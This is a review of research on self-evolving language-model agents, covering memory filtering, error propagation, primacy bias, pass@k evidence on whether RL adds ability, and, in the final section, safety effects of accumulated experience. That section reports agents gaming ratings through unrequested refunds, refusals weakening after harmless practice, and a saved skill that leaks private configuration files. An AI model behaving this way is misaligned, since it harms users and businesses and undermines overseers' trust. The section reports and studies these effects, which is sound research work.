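| Nothing new | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Everything | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Attempts a model approved | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Attempts the strict filter approved | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

The strict filter was best on all three tasks. Storing everything was worse than storing nothing on the health records and driving tasks. The differences were small on the network attacks task, where storing everything gave three fewer correct answers out of 1,200 than storing nothing, and the strict filter gave 37 more.

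The model's filter let many errors into memory. On health records, it stored 1,781 new attempts, although the agent answered only about 750 questions correctly, so at least 58% of the stored attempts were wrong. The agent still did nearly twice as well as with its original, correct records. On driving, at least 24% were wrong by the same calculation, and the agent did worse than with its original records. A memory with many errors can evidently still help if its records are much closer to the new tasks than the original ones were, but how many errors an agent can tolerate depends on the task.

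Xiong and colleagues attribute the results to what they call experience-following, in which the more closely a new task resembles a retrieved one, the more closely the agent's output resembles the stored output. They saw the same pattern with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. Their measure is a running average over the sequence of tasks, so task similarity and output similarity can rise together simply because the memory is growing.

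A second experiment gives stronger evidence of copying. AgentDriver retrieved the same records, but with the stored paths replaced by the correct ones. Performance immediately improved. When the system stored everything or relied on the model's filter, the gap between the ordinary and corrected versions widened as the agent worked, as expected if errors pass from record to record. With the strict filter, the gap closed, and after about 2,000 tasks the ordinary version was slightly ahead.

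Agents probably copy errors most easily from whole records like these, since Zhao and colleagues found that agents depend much more on stored trajectories than on distilled lessons. But lessons and skills can spread errors too. *SkillFlow* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build a library of skills over a series of tasks, reports that once an agent has stored an incorrect skill, it often repeats the flaw in later tasks. It also found that Claude Opus 4.6 could improve its stored procedures by revising them, so agents can sometimes correct an inherited error.

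### Deleting records by their results

Deletion gives a system a second chance to remove mistakes. Xiong and colleagues tried deleting records that the agent had rarely retrieved during a recent period, and records that it had used several times with an average result below a threshold. They also combined the two tests. The paper's formula for the combined method deletes only records that fail both tests, but this method left smaller memories than either test alone, so the system probably deleted records that failed either one. The table gives success rates in percent. The same judge decided what to store and scored the results.

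| Judge | Deletion | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | None | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Model | Rarely used | 30.3 | 36.4 | 59.6 |
| Model | Poor history | 32.0 | 34.0 | 53.1 |
| Model | Combined | 29.5 | 35.6 | 53.8 |
| Strict | None | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |
| Strict | Rarely used | 39.0 | 50.9 | 61.8 |
| Strict | Poor history | 42.7 | 51.8 | 67.7 |
| Strict | Combined | 42.9 | 49.8 | 63.5 |

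With the strict judge, deleting records with a poor history helped all three agents. With the model as judge, it lowered the score on network attacks by 7.6 points, because a judge that gets the task wrong can delete good examples as well as admit bad ones. Deleting rarely used records, which doesn't depend on a judge, never lowered a score by more than 1.5 points. It cut the strictly filtered health-records memory from 1,012 records to 302, which suggests that most of what a growing memory holds is redundant.

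A stored record can also do harm when it is correct. For example, the health-record questions "How many patients ever received this drug?" and "How many patients received this drug within a month of diagnosis?" share most of their words, but code that answers one is a poor template for the other. Xiong and colleagues call this misaligned experience replay, where a stored task looks similar to the new one but its output gives the agent little useful guidance.

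Xiong and colleagues found that the records deleted by their strict history test had matched new tasks about as closely as the other records had, but the agent's output had resembled the stored output much less. This difference may be partly automatic, since an output that fails is likely to differ from a stored one that worked. In the version published in July 2026, they describe misaligned replay more broadly, as records that seem correct but help little or mislead. They also point out that evaluations of later tasks provide labels for the quality of stored records without separate labelling. A strict check at storage can't provide this information, because the problem appears only when the agent uses the record for another task.

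These methods also worked under harder conditions. The agents generally did almost as well when the tasks came in three groups, one after another, as when the tasks were mixed. An EHRAgent limited to 100 records still beat one with a fixed memory of the same size, so most of the benefit came from better records rather than more of them.

### Overfitting to the first attempts

Early experience can also do lasting damage even when every record is accurate. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) describe how neural networks tend to overfit early experience so heavily that later learning suffers. In one experiment, they trained a simulated four-legged robot to run, making 100,000 updates on its first 100 transitions before continuing training normally. The robot had still not recovered after collecting almost a million new transitions.

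In another experiment, an agent made nine updates for every new transition and again learned poorly. A newly initialized agent, given the first agent's stored experience, quickly learned to run well. The stored experience evidently held enough information to learn the task, so the problem was in the first agent's network.

The proposed remedy is to reset part or all of the network at intervals while keeping the replay buffer. Performance drops after each reset, but the network soon recovers by training on the buffer, which by then contains far more than the first few attempts. Resets make high replay ratios safer because the damage from repeated early updates no longer lasts for the whole run.

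These networks were small and started from random weights. Resetting a language model to random weights would erase everything it had learned, but it can be returned to its original weights. STaR does this in every round, and RLEP restarts training once. RLEP's restarted model scored higher than the first run, as expected if there were a primacy bias, but it also had access to answers from a fully trained model.

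### When luck decides between equal approaches

An approach can also become dominant without being better than the alternatives. The Pólya urn, a standard model from probability theory, illustrates this. An urn starts with one red and one blue ball. At each turn, someone draws a ball at random, returns it and adds another of the same colour. The colours stand for two approaches that always succeed, and each ball is a stored success. A turn represents the agent retrieving a record at random, copying its approach and storing the result.

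If the first ball drawn is red, the chance of drawing red next rises from one-half to two-thirds. After two draws, the added balls are equally likely to be two red, two blue or one of each. Every possible mix remains equally likely as the urn grows, so an urn of 100 balls has the same chance of containing any number of red balls from 1 to 99. One colour makes up at least 75% of the urn in about half of all runs, and at least 90% in about a fifth.

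The imbalance then persists because a new ball hardly changes the proportions in an urn that already holds many. A larger and more varied starting store makes such an imbalance less likely. With ten balls of each colour at the start, one colour ends up with at least 75% of the balls in only about 2% of runs.

A store that replaces all its records each round is even less stable. Suppose it holds 100 successes and the model reproduces the two approaches in the same proportions, apart from random variation in sampling. The chance that two randomly chosen records show different approaches falls by an average of 1% per round and halves after about 69 rounds, and eventually one approach disappears.

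Losing one of two approaches does no harm while both are equally good, but it hurts performance when the tasks change and the lost approach would have worked better. The loss can also combine with filter error, since a shortcut that succeeds by luck early on needs fewer rounds to become dominant.

### Habits the model had from the start

Some of an agent's habits exist before it stores its first attempt. The theory of iterated learning, from research on language and culture, describes chains in which each learner learns from the previous learner's output. Griffiths and Kalish proved in 2007 that if the learners follow the rules of probability, the chain ends up reflecting their prior, the expectations they had before seeing any data.

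Suppose each learner in a chain estimates how often an expression appears by giving 90% of the weight to the data and 10% to a prior expectation of 20%. If the first learner sees the expression 80% of the time, its estimate is 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20% = 74%. On average, the distance from the prior shrinks by a tenth with each learner, so the frequency is about 41% after ten learners and 27% after twenty. The original data gradually lose their influence through these small changes.

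In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) credit Ren and colleagues (2024) with applying this result to language models. If a model's use of examples in its prompt approximates probabilistic inference, repeated training on its own output should strengthen its prior biases in every round. Guo, Wu and Yiu tested this prediction by training Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B on model-written text for ten generations. Each generation started from the original model and was trained on 50,000 passages written by the previous generation.

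They found a more complicated pattern. One measure was compositionality, which here means how consistently sentences with similar meanings have similar structures. The table gives results for Llama.

| Filter | Compositionality at the start | After 3 generations | After 10 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| Random 70% of passages | 0.41 | – | 0.33 |
| Best 70% by task scores | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.48 |

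Without a filter, the model's language became more systematic before it deteriorated. A very regular starting text showed a similar rise and fall, so the initial rise was not just the removal of noise from the original text. Keeping the passages that scored best on tests of question answering, consistency and summarization helped, but discarding passages at random didn't.

Other habits grew stronger in every generation. Irregular verb forms fell by 43% without a filter and by 15% with the task-based one. The models learned from general text rather than attempts at tasks, so the results are only indirect evidence about agents. They do show that resetting the weights is not enough to stop a bias, because every generation started from the same model and the bias still passed on through the text.

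*How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that written skills also drift towards the prior. Six models repeatedly tried to improve skills written by experts, without any tasks or results to guide them, and agents built on the same models were then tested with the rewritten skills. The average pass rate on SkillsBench, a set of 87 practical tasks, fell by 7.1 points after one rewrite and 14.6 after thirty. On a logical reasoning test, accuracy fell from 86.2% to 71.4%, about the same as with no skill.

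To estimate each model's prior, the researchers had it write ten skills from a one-sentence description of the topic. They then split the expert's skill into items, such as steps and commands, and counted how many of the ten contained each item. After thirty rewrites, the models had kept 84.2% of the items found in all ten, which they could have written without the expert's skill, but only 23.1% of those found in none.

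When the researchers restored the lost items that none of the ten contained, agents regained most of the lost pass rate on SkillsBench, about twice as much as when they restored the other lost items. The loss of expert knowledge therefore caused much of the decline. This may also explain why skills curated by people added 16.2 points on SkillsBench while skills written by models added nothing, a result cited in *Library Drift* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026).

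Editing a skill after each failure can fit it too closely to past cases. *SKILL-KD* (2026) describes a spreadsheet skill that had grown to 50 rules and 2,930 words, including repairs for particular cells in old spreadsheets. In another case, an edit fixed a real failure but weakened an earlier procedure for calculating bonuses. Rewriting a skill without feedback instead makes it more like the model's usual output. Testing each edit on a varied set of tasks guards against both problems.

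### Matching the remedy to the cause

The mechanisms can look alike from outside because in each case the agent keeps doing what it did early on. For each mechanism, the table gives a test that helps identify it and a remedy.

| Cause | Test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Filter error | Have a more reliable judge recheck a sample of accepted attempts | Use a stricter or independent judge, and start storing later |
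| Imitation of retrieved records | Replace the retrieved outputs with correct ones and see if results improve | Store selectively, and delete records that lead to poor results |
| Overfitting to early data | Train a fresh copy of the model on the same store | Reset the weights, or reuse early attempts less often |
| Chance dominance | Repeat the run and see if it settles on a different approach | Start with varied records, and reserve space for rarer approaches |
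| Prior habits | Compare the store with what the model writes without experience | Select by task results, and protect outside knowledge from rewriting |

A remedy for one cause may do nothing for another. A fresh copy of the model will learn the same shortcut if the stored experience is full of it, and even a perfect verifier will not favor either of two approaches that always succeed. Some remedies also conflict. A strict filter and a late start keep bad records out, but they would also have kept out the few early successes that stabilized Llama's training.

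The timing of a correction also matters. Suppose the developer in the shortcut example corrects the verifier after 40 rounds, so that it accepts the shortcut 70% of the time and the sound method 80%. The sound method then needs another 19 rounds to regain a majority. If the developer makes the same correction after 10 rounds, the sound method never loses its majority. If the model has completely stopped using the sound method, correcting the verifier will not bring it back, because a filter can only select from the attempts the model makes.

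## Whether the loop adds ability or sharpens what was there

A model that trains on its own successes usually scores higher afterwards, which could be explained by amplification or compounding. In amplification, the model more reliably produces solutions it could already reach with enough attempts. In compounding, each gain makes further gains possible, so the loop can take the model well past its starting point. Amplification stops raising scores once the model reliably does everything it used to do occasionally, so anyone who expects a self-evolving agent to keep improving for years assumes compounding.

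### What pass@k can separate

If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. Suppose a base model (the model before reinforcement learning) solves every problem 2% of the time. Its pass@1 is 2% and its pass@256 is 99%. A trained version that always solves 80% of the problems and never solves the rest scores 80% on both. Training has made the model 40 times better on a single attempt, but it can no longer solve a fifth of the problems, however many attempts it gets. The base model overtakes the trained one at about 80 attempts.

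Testers don't know *p*, so they collect *N* attempts, count the *c* correct ones, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(*N* − *c*, *k*) ÷ C(*N*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of *k* attempts that contain no correct one. With 2 correct attempts out of 10 and *k* = 5, it is 56 ÷ 252, so pass@5 is 78%. Putting the measured success rate of 20% into the simpler formula gives 67%, and that shortcut is too low on average.

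Pass@k can miss problems that a model is able to solve, because it counts only k attempts. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem still fails 256 times in a row about 8% of the time. Guessing, on the other hand, can inflate pass@k. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would produce the correct answer at least once in 256 tries on about 23% of the problems.

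### A loop with no teacher

Many self-improvement loops include a stronger model that writes examples or judges attempts, which makes it hard to tell whether the loop itself produced a gain. *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (Strozzi, 2026) avoids this problem by studying a loop without a stronger model. In its tasks, the model writes programs in a small language for transforming text. It might see that "Zoe Lee" becomes "L" and "Al Roy" becomes "R", and must write a program that does the same for other names. Many programs fit two examples and fail on a third. Taking the first letter of the second word and taking the last capital letter both work here, but for "Ana de la Cruz" the first gives "d" and the second gives "C".

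Strozzi made each task by sampling a random program and running it on names, dates, email addresses and codes. This makes tasks easy to create and hard to solve. The verifier runs the model's program and checks that the output matches exactly. In the tests, each task had 12 examples, and the model saw two of them.

The starting model, v0, was a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model already trained on programs with up to three parts. In each round, the current model attempted new tasks, and Strozzi kept the programs that also worked on the hidden examples and trained the next model only on those, without replaying programs from earlier rounds. The table compares v0 with v2, the model after two rounds, on 200 easy tasks (up to three parts) and 200 hard ones (up to four).

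| Model and tasks | pass@8 (%) | pass@64 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| v0, easy | 46.0 | 68.0 |
| v2, easy | 53.0 | 61.5 |
| v0, hard | 38.0 | 57.5 |
| v2, hard | 46.0 | 52.5 |

Training improved results at 8 attempts but worsened them at 64. Strozzi repeated the whole process four times, and v0 was ahead at 64 attempts every time on both sets. On the easy tasks, v0 gained 22 points when attempts increased from 8 to 64, while v2 gained only 8.5.

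Averaged over the four runs, the gains in pass@8 shrank from 7.2 points in the first round to 1.9 in the second on easy tasks, and from 5.1 to 2.8 on hard tasks. Strozzi says that every run slowed down, but in the run with full published counts, the model gained eight hard tasks in each round. Two rounds are too few to establish a trend.

The number of different correct programs the model found per solved training task rose from 2.79 to 4.05, while the share of test tasks it could solve at least once in 64 attempts fell. Variety within solved problems therefore does not reliably indicate how many problems a model can solve.

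In a separate part of the experiment, Strozzi improved results without retraining the program writer. A critic, built on the same base model, was trained to choose among programs that fit the visible examples. It solved 9.1 percentage points more of the tasks than a simple choice did, and the entire gain came from tasks where the candidates disagreed on the hidden examples. This too is amplification, since the critic can only pick a program that the model has already written.

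The verifier is exact, so filter errors probably didn't cause the narrowing. But v0 had already been modified from its base model, and the experiment covers only one small model and one artificial language. It also trained the model to imitate successes, a method that cannot reward partly correct programs or push the model towards approaches it hasn't tried.

### Reasoning models and their base models

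The wider dispute began with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The paper tested models before and after reinforcement learning, using mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better when given few attempts at each problem, but the starting models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of university-level science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts.

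Lucky guesses do not explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest grade-school problems the models had solved. The base model reasoned soundly at least once on 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model on 23 of 25. The same crossover appeared in programming, where a guess almost never passes every test.

They also argued that the trained model's solutions already exist in the base model's range of outputs. Their evidence is perplexity, the inverse of the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is low when a model assigns a text high probability. Under the base model, the trained model's answers had about the same perplexity as the base model's own more typical answers. This is weaker evidence than the crossover because it comes from two problems and because perplexity can miss a single decisive step. If one token in a 1,000-token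 answer has a probability of one in a million, it raises the perplexity by only 1.4%, yet the base model would almost never write that answer.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar result on easier problems. After training, a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 29 grade-school problems that it had previously got wrong when it always chose the most probable token. The original model solved all 29 when given 64 random attempts at each.

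*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) gives a mathematical reason for the crossover. Suppose strategy A solves 90% of problems and strategy B solves only the other 10%. A model that uses A 60% of the time and B otherwise has a pass@1 of 58%. Reinforcement favours A because it succeeds more often. Once the model uses A 99% of the time, pass@1 is 89%, but pass@64 has fallen from almost 100% to 95% because the model so rarely tries B.

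Liu proves that if each strategy is the only way to solve certain problems, every gain in pass@1 must lower success on some problem. If the base model's hardest problems also depend on strategies with below-average success, the base model must outperform the trained model at large *k*. The abstract's broader conclusion, that reinforcement cannot widen what a model can solve, doesn't follow in general, because the proof assumes that training changes only how often the model picks each strategy. This assumption excludes new strategies and better execution of old ones.

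### Gains hidden behind losses

A falling pass@256 shows that a model lost more problems than it gained, but it may still have gained some. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) counted both gains and losses. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes through a set of competition problems and tested it on 976 others, with 256 attempts at each. The original model solved 711 of the 976 problems. The trained model solved 38 of the remaining 265 and no longer solved 152 of the 711.

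Some of these changes are due to chance, since a model that solves a problem once in 300 attempts will sometimes succeed within 256 and sometimes not. If training had changed nothing, a problem with five successes across both tests would have all five in the later test only 3% of the time. Three of the 38 gains had at least five successes, compared with 32 of the 152 losses. Chance alone should produce as many of these strong gains as strong losses, so the losses are clearly real, but the evidence for real gains comes from only a few problems.

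Chen, Zheng and colleagues attribute the losses to further training on problems the model can already solve. If one of eight attempts succeeds, the estimated success rate is 12.5%, which implies a pass@256 of almost exactly 100%. More training on that problem can raise pass@1 but can barely raise pass@256, and it still concentrates probability on the solutions the model already prefers. Between the fifth and twentieth passes, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

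Training only on problems with no success in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the original model's on the harder benchmarks. GRPO would learn nothing from a group of eight failed attempts, so the training gave each wrong answer a reward of −1, which lowers its probability and leaves more for other answers. Many of these problems were still within the original model's reach, however, since a model with a 5% success rate on a problem usually fails all eight attempts but would almost certainly succeed at least once in 256.

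Their full method gives most weight to problems with few successes. The table compares it with GRPO.

| Benchmark | Original, pass@1 / pass@256 (%) | GRPO (%) | Their method (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 64.5 / 96.2 | 77.5 / 93.0 | 75.6 / 96.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 7.4 / 53.3 | 10.8 / 46.7 | 9.9 / 63.3 |

On OlympiadBench and Minerva, the method matched the original model's pass@256 to within 0.2 points. Its 10-point gain on AIME amounts to three problems out of 30, from a single training run. These results are therefore stronger evidence that training can preserve the original model's abilities than that it adds many new ones.

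### Problems the starting model never solved

Longer training produced some of the first strong counterexamples to the view that training only sharpens existing ability. According to Strozzi's summary, *ProRL* (2025) trained a model on varied tasks for thousands of steps, periodically resetting the reference model that limits how far training can drift. The trained model had a higher pass@k at every *k* and solved some problems where the base model's success rate was zero. Strozzi objects that such zeros can come from testing too few cases. In the string-transformation study, every category that rose from zero contained five tasks or fewer.

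That objection doesn't apply to *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025), which adapted a puzzle game about sorting robots into a programming language that no model could have seen. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solved none of 100 test problems in 128 attempts at each. Ordinary GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward made no progress, as expected when every attempt fails.

Sun and colleagues then rewarded the model for the share of test cases each program passed. Its progress soon levelled off with almost no complete solutions, but it had improved enough to produce one occasionally. They then switched back to the pass-or-fail reward. For about 450 steps the model solved fewer than 1% of the problems, then it rapidly improved until it solved nearly all of them. Its pass@128 on the test problems rose from 0% to 100%, which sharpening existing solutions can't plausibly explain. In related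 tests, the new skill carried over to harder and recombined problems, but much less to problems that needed a different kind of solution.

Training that sharpens steps a model already knows may also add ability, by letting the model solve whole problems it almost never solved before. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that success falls exponentially with the length of a chain of reasoning. If a model gets each of 30 steps right 70% of the time, it completes the chain about once in 44,000 attempts, and its pass@256 is 0.6%. Raising each step to 95% raises the success rate for the whole chain to 21% and pass@256 to almost 100%.

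Experiments disagree about whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine steps in the first place:

- Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found that models trained on Countdown went on to solve larger puzzles and to produce solutions with unfamiliar structures.
- In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), a 1-billion-parameter Llama model first learned single skills, and reinforcement learning then taught it to combine them. It scored 36.9% on unfamiliar combinations, compared with 10.5% for a model that had imitated worked examples of combined problems.
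- In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning extended two-part problems to chains of three to five, but only if the model had already seen two-part examples.
- *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?* (2025) reports no improvement from 0% when the model had seen only single operations.

A likely explanation is that the verifier has nothing to reward until the model happens to combine the steps correctly. Sun and colleagues used partial credit to provide something to reward.

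### When replay narrows and when it preserves

Training narrows a model's range partly because it rewards only the solutions that happen to appear. If a correct approach has a probability of 1%, a group of 16 attempts misses it 85% of the time, and reinforcing the other successes then makes it less likely. A group of 512 misses it only 0.6% of the time. In *BroRL*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) derived this effect for a single training step. They also took a *ProRL* model that had stopped improving after 3,000 steps and raised the number of attempts per question from 16 to 512. Its mathematics scores began to rise again, while further training with 16 attempts lowered them. Yue and colleagues had found only a slight benefit from increasing the number of attempts from 8 to 32, perhaps because 32 is too few.

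Replay can strengthen the narrowing or counteract it, depending on what the buffer holds. Suppose a model once split its successes evenly between approaches A and B and now uses A 90% of the time. A buffer of mixed ages might contain 30% B. If half of each batch comes from this buffer and half from fresh successes, B makes up 20% of the batch, twice its share of the fresh successes. A buffer that holds only the latest successes contains 10% B, and replaying it reinforces A again. Choosing the answers the current model is most confident in, as ExGRPO does, would probably favour A even more.

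Perfect importance weighting cancels, on average, the extra influence that replay gives B. An old B attempt from the time of the even split has a weight of 0.1 ÷ 0.5 = 0.2, and an old A attempt has a weight of 0.9 ÷ 0.5 = 1.8. After weighting, the old attempts count as 90% A and 10% B, the same as fresh ones. Replay still lowers the chance of missing B altogether, because the buffer holds more examples of it. But most of replay's preserving effect must come from leaving old attempts partly uncorrected, which also biases the updates.

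These conditions help reconcile the results. Strozzi trained only on recent successes, and coverage shrank. Arnal and colleagues mixed old and recent attempts, and pass@k improved more than pass@1. They measured those gains against training without replay, so the replayed model may still have had lower coverage than its base model. A direct test would be to repeat Strozzi's experiment with v0's programs kept in the training set.

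The choice of questions matters too. If Chen, Zheng and colleagues are right, replaying questions with a 50% success rate should raise pass@1 but not pass@256. When they trained without the questions that the model solved at least six times in eight, pass@256 on OlympiadBench was 77.2%, compared with 73.7% when they trained on all questions, and pass@1 was only 0.6 points lower. A replay system could apply the same rule by retiring questions once the model solves them six times in eight, rather than when it solves them every time, as ExGRPO does.

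### Closed loops and new information

In a closed loop, the model writes its own attempts and learns only whether each one passed, which is little information. If an attempt has a 2% chance of success, learning the result gives 0.14 bits on average, and if success is impossible, it gives none. An error message or a retrieved document can give the model information it didn't have. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes data that a model collects by interacting with an environment from data that it generates from its own knowledge.

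A closed loop can still discover things, because verdicts add up over many attempts. Game-playing programs found new strategies this way, as Yue and colleagues acknowledge. The limit depends on the verifier as well as the model. Sun and colleagues' loop had no teacher, but its verifier counted passed test cases, and that extra detail was enough to get past a score of zero. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and found that self-improvement is strongest where verification is strongest. Verification ranged from formal proof checkers, the strongest, to a model's opinion of its own work, the weakest.

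Access to tools may also extend what a model can do, although there is little direct evidence. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter agent to answer questions with a search tool. They varied the number of attempts and the number of searches per attempt, because some questions can't be answered with one search however often the agent tries. For example, to find the nationality of a film's director, the agent must first identify the director.

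On 100 questions of this type, with 64 attempts and up to five rounds of interaction each, the trained agent solved 81 and the original 77. The trained agent gained five questions and lost one. Zhai and colleagues call this a genuine expansion, but if training had no effect, a split at least that uneven in the trained agent's favour would still occur 11% of the time. On mathematics problems without the tool, where they expected no effect, the trained agent gained three problems and lost three.

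The comparison with imitation is more convincing. An agent fine-tuned on expert search records for the same training questions solved only 73. The agent trained by reinforcement learning solved nine questions that the imitation-trained agent could not, while the imitation-trained agent solved one that the other could not. Imitation also cut the average number of different search sequences per question from 40 to 15, while reinforcement learning raised it slightly to 46. Learning from an expert's successes can evidently narrow an agent more than learning from its own.

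Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) saw the opposite effect in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* when they chose outside examples to fit the model. In each of three rounds, they used 256 attempts per problem to find problems the model could barely solve or just failed to solve. They fine-tuned it on a teacher's solutions to 20 of these, then continued with ordinary GRPO. Average pass@256 across five models rose 9.8 points above the starting models, while GRPO alone lowered it by 0.5. Yue and colleagues had likewise found that a model trained on a stronger model's reasoning outperformed its base model at every *k*. In both cases the new ability came at least partly from the teacher, so neither result shows what a model can achieve with its own experience alone.

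For gains to compound, solving new problems must also lead to further gains. In Chen, Zheng and colleagues' run, the model could solve 70 of the 265 initially unsolved problems after two passes through the training set, but only 38 after twenty. Strozzi's average gains shrank from one round to the next, and agents that repeatedly internalized their own lessons often collapsed. Sun and colleagues come closest to showing compounding, because partial solutions led to complete ones, but their model stopped improving once it had mastered that family of puzzles. Further improvement would have required a supply of harder problems and a verifier that could still score better failed attempts above worse ones.

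## How accumulated experience changes safe behaviour

A verifier usually checks whether an agent completed its task, not whether the agent should have refused it or whether the result harmed someone. An agent that learns from its successes can therefore become more capable but less safe. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) call this misevolution, meaning self-evolution that deviates in unintended ways and leads to undesirable or harmful behaviour. Researchers disagree about whether ordinary work can cause it without an attacker.

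### What the score leaves out

Shao and colleagues give the example of a customer-service agent that learns to associate refunds with high ratings and starts offering refunds nobody asked for. Suppose, with invented numbers, that its memory holds two lessons, "offer a refund" and "check whether a refund is due". It uses each ten times and gets nine high ratings with the first and six with the second. EvolveR's scoring formula would score them 0.83 and 0.58, so the system favours the refund lesson. If the company owed only half of those refunds, it lost money on the rest. The ratings don't include that loss, and a more accurate judge would not help because every rating is correct.

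Shao and colleagues use the term "deployment-time reward hacking" for when a deployed agent takes a shortcut that its records link to high scores but that goes against the interests of the user or the business.

Practising only on harmless tasks could also weaken an agent's refusals, because the agent never stores a case in which refusing was right. When a harmful request arrives, the agent retrieves examples of completing similar tasks and tends to copy them. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, therefore warns that evidence of greater capability does not show that an agent is safe.

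### Fewer refusals after harmless practice

Shao and colleagues tested how accumulated experience changes safe behaviour in SE-Agent, a coding agent that distils strategies from its past attempts. The agent, running on Qwen3-Coder-480B, worked through SWE-bench Verified for three rounds. They then gave it requests for harmful software, with its strategies in the prompt. Refusals fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of requests that produced harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. For the remaining 25% of requests, the agent neither refused nor produced code that counted as a successful attack, so the drop in refusals overstates the increase in harm.

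*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on websites and in a simulated household. The agents gathered experience only from harmless tasks, then received harmful instructions. To control for prompt length, the researchers replaced the retrieved experience with extra system instructions of equal length. The table gives the percentage of harmful instructions that agents using ReasoningBank carried out.

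| Model | Websites: before | With experience | With longer instructions | Household: before | With experience | With longer instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 | 21.2 | 27.9 | 23.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 | 30.1 | 36.8 | 26.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 | 24.5 | 32.3 | 24.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 | 25.3 | 27.9 | 22.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 | 15.6 | 24.5 | 16.0 |

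Prompt length doesn't explain the change. Zhao and colleagues attribute it to the content of the experience, but their control also changed the format. In earlier tests, agents kept much of ReasoningBank's benefit when nonsense replaced its lessons, so anything that looks like a lesson might encourage an agent to act. A control with nonsense lessons would settle whether the content or the format is responsible.

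The researchers also read the cases in which experience turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Most involved stored procedures that were harmless in themselves, such as opening a container and placing something in it. But in 18% to 39% of the household cases, the experience mainly helped the agent format its output correctly. Formatting errors had previously made the agent fail at those harmful tasks, so the experience made it more competent without making it less cautious.

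### Evidence that harmless experience is often safe

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Practice Makes Unsafe*, found much less harm from harmless practice. They tested 21 combinations of agents and skill-writing methods. Blocks of three malicious tasks alternated with blocks of three harmless ones, and each sequence ended with three harmless tasks in a new session, where only the saved skills remained. In one example, a user has the agent write a script that sends private configuration files to an outside address and save it as the team's standard. A later user who asks for the standard scripts gets the same leak.

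The agents did harm in 13.1% of the final tasks on average, compared with 1.5% when Mao and colleagues replaced the malicious tasks with harmless ones. They conclude that exposure to malicious tasks causes the harm. But they measured harm during ordinary tasks, whereas Zhao and colleagues measured obedience to harmful requests. An agent could remain harmless in ordinary tasks while becoming less likely to refuse harmful requests.

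Even harm during ordinary tasks may depend on the system. Mao and colleagues report that two combinations, tested separately, caused harm in 16.0% of final tasks without any malicious exposure. If the experiments are comparable, those two combinations must account for nearly all the harm in the 1.5% average.

Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2026) also used harmless tasks in *TAME* and told the agent only whether each answer was correct. They then froze the memory and tested the agent for safety, robustness, truthfulness, privacy and fairness, where these applied. The table gives the percentage of acceptable responses with an empty memory and after the final stage.

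| Tasks | Qwen3-32B, ReasoningBank | Qwen3-32B, Dynamic Cheatsheet | GPT-5.2, ReasoningBank | GPT-5.2, Dynamic Cheatsheet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 80.2 → 79.9 | 75.3 → 81.5 | 81.3 → 79.8 | 71.4 → 78.2 |
| Mathematics | 55.0 → 50.7 | 60.9 → 55.3 | 69.0 → 67.3 | 68.3 → 66.7 |
| Tool use | 77.5 → 76.2 | 69.8 → 67.8 | 75.8 → 58.1 | 66.4 → 60.4 |
| Code | 46.2 → 39.5 | 39.7 → 39.0 | 84.6 → 84.4 | 78.7 → 80.0 |

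Most scores fell, usually by only a few points, with the largest drop in tool use. A single figure for the effect of experience on safety would hide these differences.

Experience can also make an agent safer if safety is part of what it learns. *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026) describes a household agent that stores lessons about hazards, such as turning off the stove only after the food has cooked. As the agent practised on 60 episodes, it handled hazards better in 90 separate test episodes.

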